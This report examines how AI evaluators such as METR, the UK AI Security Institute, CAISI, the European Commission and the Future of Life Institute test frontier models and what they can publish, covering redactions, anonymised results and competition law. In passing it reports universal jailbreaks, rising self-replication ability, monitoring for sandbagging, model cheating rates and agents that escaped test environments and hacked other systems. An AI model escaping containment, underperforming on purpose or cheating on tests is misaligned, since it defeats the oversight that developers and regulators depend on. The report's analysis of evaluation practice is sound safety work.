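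The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

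In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What METR could say about the redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR had described this approach to transparency in October.

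These terms were better than METR's earlier ones. Anthropic could edit METR's text for the September summary on Mythos 5.1, though METR approved the final version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that even allowed Anthropic to block the review, but Anthropic made no redactions to it.

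In November METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact information to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR listed the important items in a table, though it found some hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

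Readers can partly check the 1.9, because METR published the index graph and outsiders such as dprkay could redraw it. They can tell from the disclosure that they have to take the 80% on trust, because the reasons for it are hidden. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent reader of the same documents might reach a different figure.

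METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. The right to publish conclusions is less useful if a company can stop work on a subject before the evaluator reaches one.

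### Deep access or public evidence

Anthropic defends confidentiality as necessary for deep access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. It therefore shows this information to outside evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants them to understand its systems as well as it does. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators received access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

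Anthropic calls this arrangement embedded evaluation and plans to expand it. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can watch models during training, follow decisions and talk to staff, but that no standards exist yet for what they should see or how they should report it. Evaluators at different companies could therefore produce reports that readers can't compare.

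In September, before the redacted assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies need detailed knowledge of each other's safety practices to develop common standards, and they mainly get it from public documents, because sharing it privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Public evidence also lets outside scientists take part, and they have less to gain than company staff from moving fast. Finally, readers can judge an evaluator's competence only if they can see how it reached its conclusions. Otherwise, a company can choose a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing.

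Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a good answer to part of this. Publishing which training methods gave the largest gains could speed up competitors and increase the risk METR was studying. The reason applies less to details of how a company monitors its models, because competitors that copied them would usually become safer. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property.

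But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much of the hidden evidence is dangerous rather than just commercially valuable. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

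A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's judgement without making the evidence public. If it independently estimated AI's share of the acceleration at 75%, readers would have good reason to trust METR's 80%. An estimate of 30% would show that the hidden evidence could be interpreted in very different ways. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. People Anthropic did not choose could then examine it, though they would probably need technical help to interpret it. Anthropic could also release the redacted details once they were too old to help a competitor.

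## What government testers and public graders see across companies

METR's study of Anthropic examined one company in depth. Government institutes usually learn less about each company but test more of them, and at first they published little of what they found. The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, for two years it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. In December 2025 it published its first overview, based on tests of more than 30 models.

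### Trends without names

Several findings in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* depend on having tested many models. In late 2023, the best models solved fewer than 9% of the apprentice-level hacking tasks, and the best models two years later solved 50%. On 11 tasks related to self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The institute also found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests, for every system it tested. An auditor of one model could have found one of these jailbreaks but couldn't have learned that the other systems had them too.

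AISI also compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack, using GPQA scores and the success rates of attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. AISI concludes that a model's resistance depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into protecting it. But an R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and if the comparison covered 20 models, the true correlation could be as high as 0.66.

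The report doesn't name the models or companies behind these results. AISI wanted to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Most of the charts show only the best score so far, and some call individual systems "Model A" or "Model B". The institute's first published results, in May 2024, gave each model a colour as a pseudonym. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) lists some of the findings, including that two models could complete simple software engineering tasks. The colours let a reader check whether the same two models also did well in chemistry.

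Because the report doesn't name the systems, one of its most striking results is hard to interpret. AISI compared two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first for biological misuse and more than 7 hours to jailbreak the second, about 40 times as long. If one company made both, its safeguards improved a lot, but if different companies made them, the second company's safeguards may always have been better. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours. Differences between companies can therefore be very large, and customers would want to know which systems were weak.

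Pooling results can also hide how little evidence there is about a particular company. An automatic monitor searched more than 2,700 records of AISI's tests and found none in which a model wrote that it intended to underperform. If the monitor catches every case and the runs are independent, the true rate across this mix of models is probably below about 0.1%. But if only 50 of the records came from one company's models, that company's rate could be as high as 6%.

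AISI plotted each model at its original release date but sometimes tested a later version, so it may have understated the pace of progress. Readers cannot correct the dates themselves. Someone who knows the industry could guess some of the models from their release dates or GPQA scores, but a guess is a poor basis for choosing a supplier.

### What each official body can obtain

The UK and US institutes depend on companies' cooperation, while the European Commission can now demand access.

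| Body | What it can obtain | Can it insist? | What it may publish or pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Models before and after release, sometimes with safeguards off, and some non-public tools | No | Selected results, without proprietary or security-sensitive information. It passes findings to companies, security partners and foreign counterparts |
| US CAISI | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | No | Other agencies can take part in tests. The announced terms include no rule on publication |
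| US agencies under the June 2026 order | The most capable models at hacking, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them | No | Nondisclosure terms apply. Agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers |
| European Commission | Documents and access to general-purpose models, including source code | Yes | It must protect trade secrets, but may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that guarantee confidentiality |

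AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises the institute "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. The memorandum runs for 36 months, is not legally binding and contains no terms on publishing test results. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which is also voluntary, commits both sides to continue their joint research on security risks. Both documents allow separate binding agreements, which could contain stricter terms.

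AISI has obtained more than ordinary access. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. AISI can also switch off some models' cyber filters, as in the tests behind the July incident. But it says it often can't train the models it tests, so it usually can't use the method that worked best in the sandbagging game.

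The AI Security Institute set its publication rule when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. It aims to publish a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) explains that it also shares findings with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts.

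Even the list of models AISI can test is confidential. In January 2026, the government was asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given for Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to answer, citing "commercial and security sensitivities", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So if AISI publishes nothing about a new model, outsiders can't tell whether the company refused access, AISI chose not to test the model, or the results are secret.

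In the United States, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first agreements between CAISI's predecessor and two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Evaluators from across government can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI may therefore have one of the broadest baselines for comparing models, but the public can see only a small part of it.

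The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a second route to government testing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs security agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer these models for government testing for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes this as 30 days before public release, but public release may come later. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't provide for sharing them with the public or foreign institutes.

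The European Commission also had to negotiate at first. PPC Land reports that on 1 June it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale, TNW reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). It can also fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

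Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether a company complies with the law when its documents don't settle the question. The Commission can request access through the company's interface or to the source code, and can fine a company that refuses. This gives it better access than the UK institute has, but the power is meant for investigating particular concerns and may not justify routinely testing every company's models to build a baseline. Article 78 also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, which limits what it can publish.

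The Commission's first major use of its new position could involve OpenAI and Anthropic at once. TNW's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) says that by mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Both had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If the Commission asks both the same questions, it could see whether one lacks a precaution that the other considers normal.

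### The secret US framework

The US government has refused to publish the rules of its testing framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalized the framework in August but not released it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Writing for the plaintiff, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress.

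The order rules out mandatory licensing. But in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). After that, a company may not feel free to decline a voluntary test.

The lawsuit has produced very little. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a first release of 132 pages in September, almost all redacted. On 30 October, the government declined to hand over the key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

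Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of withheld documents. The framework is a seven-page file dated 31 July. Another 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model, which suggests the arrangement is already in use. The government says disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security and that it can't release any part separately. It also cites commercial confidentiality for the partner lists. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these arguments.

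Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the benchmark's questions became public, developers could train on them, and a list of trusted partners could reveal a company's customers. But outsiders need to know the general rules to find out whether every company faces the same test and threshold, and what testers may publish afterwards. Without those rules, a customer would learn very little from a statement that a model passed the government's review.

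### Grading companies from outside

Graders who rely on public evidence can name companies freely. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a safety index twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies across 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best, and FLI averaged the grades.

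| Company | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the ranking, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. But the survey also gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, and taking part is one of the 37 indicators, so a secretive company can score badly even if its internal practices are good. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.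 xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition in which it didn't answer the survey, though reviewers also found serious gaps in its tests of dangerous capabilities.

Some differences in the table are also tiny, such as Z.ai's 0.01-point lead over Alibaba. If one of the seven reviewers had given Alibaba a D− (0.7) instead of an F (0) in one of the six areas, Alibaba's score would have risen by 0.7 / 7 / 6, or about 0.017, enough to put it ahead of Z.ai. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The gap of more than two points between Anthropic and Mistral is much safer evidence of a real difference.

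FLI has a stake in one of its indicators, which rewards companies for endorsing a call that FLI itself organised. The call, from October 2025, was to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could disagree with it and still test its models carefully.

FLI's larger weakness is that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It can't examine an unreleased model, and it doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough. It also depends on what testers are allowed to say in public. One of its indicators is "Pre-deployment external safety testing", but the UK government won't confirm which companies give AISI early access, so FLI often has to rely on the company's word for whether the test took place.

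### Access and freedom to compare

Bodies with access to companies' models sometimes name the companies, despite the pattern in these examples. In 2026, AISI named Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 when it published their results on the same hacking tests, and named OpenAI and Anthropic when it published their models' cheating rates. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI also named the model.

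The named results were useful to other governments. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reports that several countries took an interest in AISI's evaluation of Mythos and, according to Technology Secretary Liz Kendall, wanted to learn from the institute's work. An anonymous result would have been less helpful to a country deciding how to prepare for Mythos.

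Naming models did not end AISI's access either. AISI published cheating rates for OpenAI's models in July and still tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. But one company's behaviour is limited evidence. OpenAI may accept criticism because it wants a good relationship with governments. Another company might have refused to take part, and the UK's policy of not discussing access would hide that refusal.

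The public graders have some access. FLI surveys companies about their internal deployments and about any financial ties between them and their evaluators, and it publishes the answers. But FLI can't check those answers against a model or a document.

A better predictor of what evaluators publish is whether they could have obtained the information without the developer. Anyone with an account can test a public model, so a company has a weak claim to keep its score secret. It has a stronger claim over an unreleased model or the design of its monitoring, and METR's confidentiality rules follow a similar division. AISI is sometimes an exception, because it has published results for named, released models tested without their usual safeguards, which ordinary users can't repeat. It could probably also name the systems in more of the Trends Report's safeguard comparisons, but only after companies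 had fixed the flaws, since naming a weak system could help attackers choose a target.

### Passing on lessons without secrets

When evaluators can't name companies, they often publish combined results, but these can still reveal individual companies' scores. Suppose an evaluator reports that four companies' safeguards block 80% of attacks on average. A year later it adds a fifth company, the first four companies' results haven't changed, and the average is 70%. Anyone can calculate the fifth company's result as 5 × 70 − 4 × 80 = 30%. If the average covers only two companies, each can calculate the other's score from its own.

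The evaluator could instead tell each company its own result and the range of the others, which would give a company with weak safeguards a reason to improve. For customers, the evaluator could publish results under pseudonyms that stay the same across all its tests, as AISI did with colours. Researchers could then look for unusual residuals without knowing which company made each model, although a model with a distinctive pattern of scores would be easy to identify.

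Evaluators can also share what they learn from one model by repeating the test on others. If AISI finds a new way around company A's safeguards, it can try the same attack on the systems of B and C and tell each company about any weakness in its own system. B can then act on the warning without knowing where the idea came from. This works less well if the attack depends on confidential details of A's safeguards, because B might infer how A's system works, so A would probably have to agree first.

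Sharing methods reveals less about any company than sharing results does. The Frontier Model Forum says that the lack of technical standards makes third-party results hard to compare. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is trying to improve this, and the AI Security Institute reports that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice. The network's members can agree on scoring, repeated runs and what to report without exchanging results.

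Sharing the test questions is riskier, because each additional institute that holds them could leak them. If each of the network's ten members had a hypothetical 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%. Members should therefore probably share the most sensitive tests only with the institutes that will run them.

Institutes can also exchange results. At the network's first meeting in 2024, members agreed to share findings from their own evaluations "as appropriate". The UK has since signed an agreement with Australia, whose AI safety institute was still being set up in May. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says the two countries aim to share information on new capabilities, risks and testing practice. Sharing this information could give a small institute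 a baseline it could not afford to build. But a company that gives its unreleased model to one government may worry that nine others will learn the results. The US order's nondisclosure terms could also prevent American agencies from passing on what they find.

The UK and US institutes avoid part of this problem when a company works with both, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done on safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* promises shared data and joint publications. Joint publications can make lessons available to everyone, but the company has a say in what they include, so they suit research on methods better than criticism of that company's models.

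A technical solution might reduce the need for trust. ExecutiveGov reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential. In principle, software can calculate an average from several companies' results without revealing the individual scores. This would not prevent the subtraction described above, and it is poorly suited to finding new kinds of misbehaviour, because someone usually has to read what the models did.

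### Competition law

Companies could also share lessons directly, but competition law makes them cautious. The law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, and exchanging sensitive business information can help them do so. Exchanging it through an intermediary can still be illegal. An evaluator that told one company when a rival planned to release a model could therefore create a legal problem as well as breach the rival's confidence.

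On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

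The suit is about slowing development, so it is weak evidence that sharing test results is illegal. It may still make company lawyers more careful about any joint work. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) found that most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance could be enough for evaluation, because most of the useful lessons are very different from the information cartels need. A warning that monitors miss a certain kind of tampering doesn't help companies fix prices or delay products. Release dates, prices and plans for computing power might, but an evaluator can leave them out. It can also publish the warning instead of sending it to a few large companies, so smaller competitors get it at the same time.
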